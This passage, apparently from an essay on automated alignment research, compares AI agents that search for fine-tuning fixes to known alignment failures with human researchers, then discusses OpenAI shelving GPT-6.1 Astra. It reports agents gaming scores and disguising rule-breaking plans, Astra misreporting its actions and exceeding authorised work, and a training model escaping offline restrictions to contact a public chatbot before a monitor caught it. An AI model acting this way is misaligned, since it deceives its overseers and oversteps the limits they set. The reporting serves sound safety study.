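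Scores rose on all ten failures. The researchers also held back a test for each failure that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on every one. They then used these hidden tests to choose one leading method per failure and tried it in conversations with an automated auditor, where it did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the result did not generalise.

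### The comparison with human researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that for deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for the human ideas.

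Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could try again after each result, but the people submitted an idea without seeing how it scored. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points too high. That is too small to explain the difference on deception, but the chance to revise might explain it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact, and a few hours of revision could have fixed some of those ideas. Researchers at the leading companies might also have had better ideas and more reason to work on them.

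Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in a few it disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the winning methods came from detected cheating.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, gave the early version an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the automated auditor's score, and the final score comes from the same kind of audit, so the result lacks the independent check that the auditor provided for the small models.

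### Whether a search adds understanding

A search of this kind can find a repair without finding out why the model misbehaved, much as doctors had effective anaesthetics long before they knew where the drugs act. The agents had to describe each method and their reasons for it before training, which prevented them from making up the reasons afterwards. But they did not have to predict how well it would work or where it would fail, and they learned mostly from the scores.

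Starting from a human idea also made little difference to the search. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents in both groups had read the same literature, so every run drew on human knowledge. The comparison tested only what an experienced researcher could add to that literature in a day.

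The 1,601 attempts are still useful because they show regularities that a theory of fine-tuning should explain, though they don't yet supply that theory. Almost three quarters trained the small model on its own answers, and the monitor kept out answers from stronger models, so the small models must already have been largely capable of the better behaviour. More training data did not raise scores. More complicated methods scored higher, but mainly because they came later in a search. When Chen and colleagues restricted either the data or the training objective in one run, the objective mattered more.

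The methods also worked on hidden tests and larger models without a new search, which Rao's 40 examples could not do once the lengths matched. But each new failure needed its own search. Chen and colleagues propose training a forecaster to predict whether a method will work before anyone tries it. They mainly want to save time on expensive experiments, but the forecaster would also be a good test of understanding if its reasons were correct as well as its scores.

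An automated search for repairs can only improve behaviour that researchers already know how to measure. The title of Chen's paper limits the claim to well-characterised failures, although a post about the work on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), also worked on known problems such as sycophancy and political bias. Betley's team found emergent misalignment because they were curious about the model's negative descriptions of itself. An agent working to improve scores on known failures would have had no reason to ask a coding model questions unrelated to code, such as what it wished for.

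Some important alignment questions also have no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such questions could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had aligned a model. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and chose their ten failures partly because public tests can show whether a repair works.

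### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI faced the problem of side effects in a far more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and dropped its plan to release it in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. It did not accurately report what it had done in some tests, and it tended to go beyond the work that users had authorised without checking with them first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

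The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. It seems plausible that training a model to keep going also makes it less likely to stop and ask, but the published reports don't establish that one caused the other.

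The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can catch such faults, but weaker evidence about the company's understanding. If OpenAI could have predicted the effect of its training accurately, it would probably have changed the training before planning a release. But a company might understand a trade-off well and still not know how to avoid it. Repeatedly training and testing a model corrects faults after they appear, much as a driver corrects his speed by watching the speedometer, and it can work well for any fault that the tests reveal.

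Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models at the end of September because of a separate incident. On 20 September, a different model that was supposed to work offline during training got round the restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

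Automated researchers could in principle work on faults like those of GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI can now measure them. But Chen's agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train and the tests were fixed. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and that measuring them will take many such runs. Trial and error would then be slow and expensive, so it would be much more valuable to be able to predict which changes will work.
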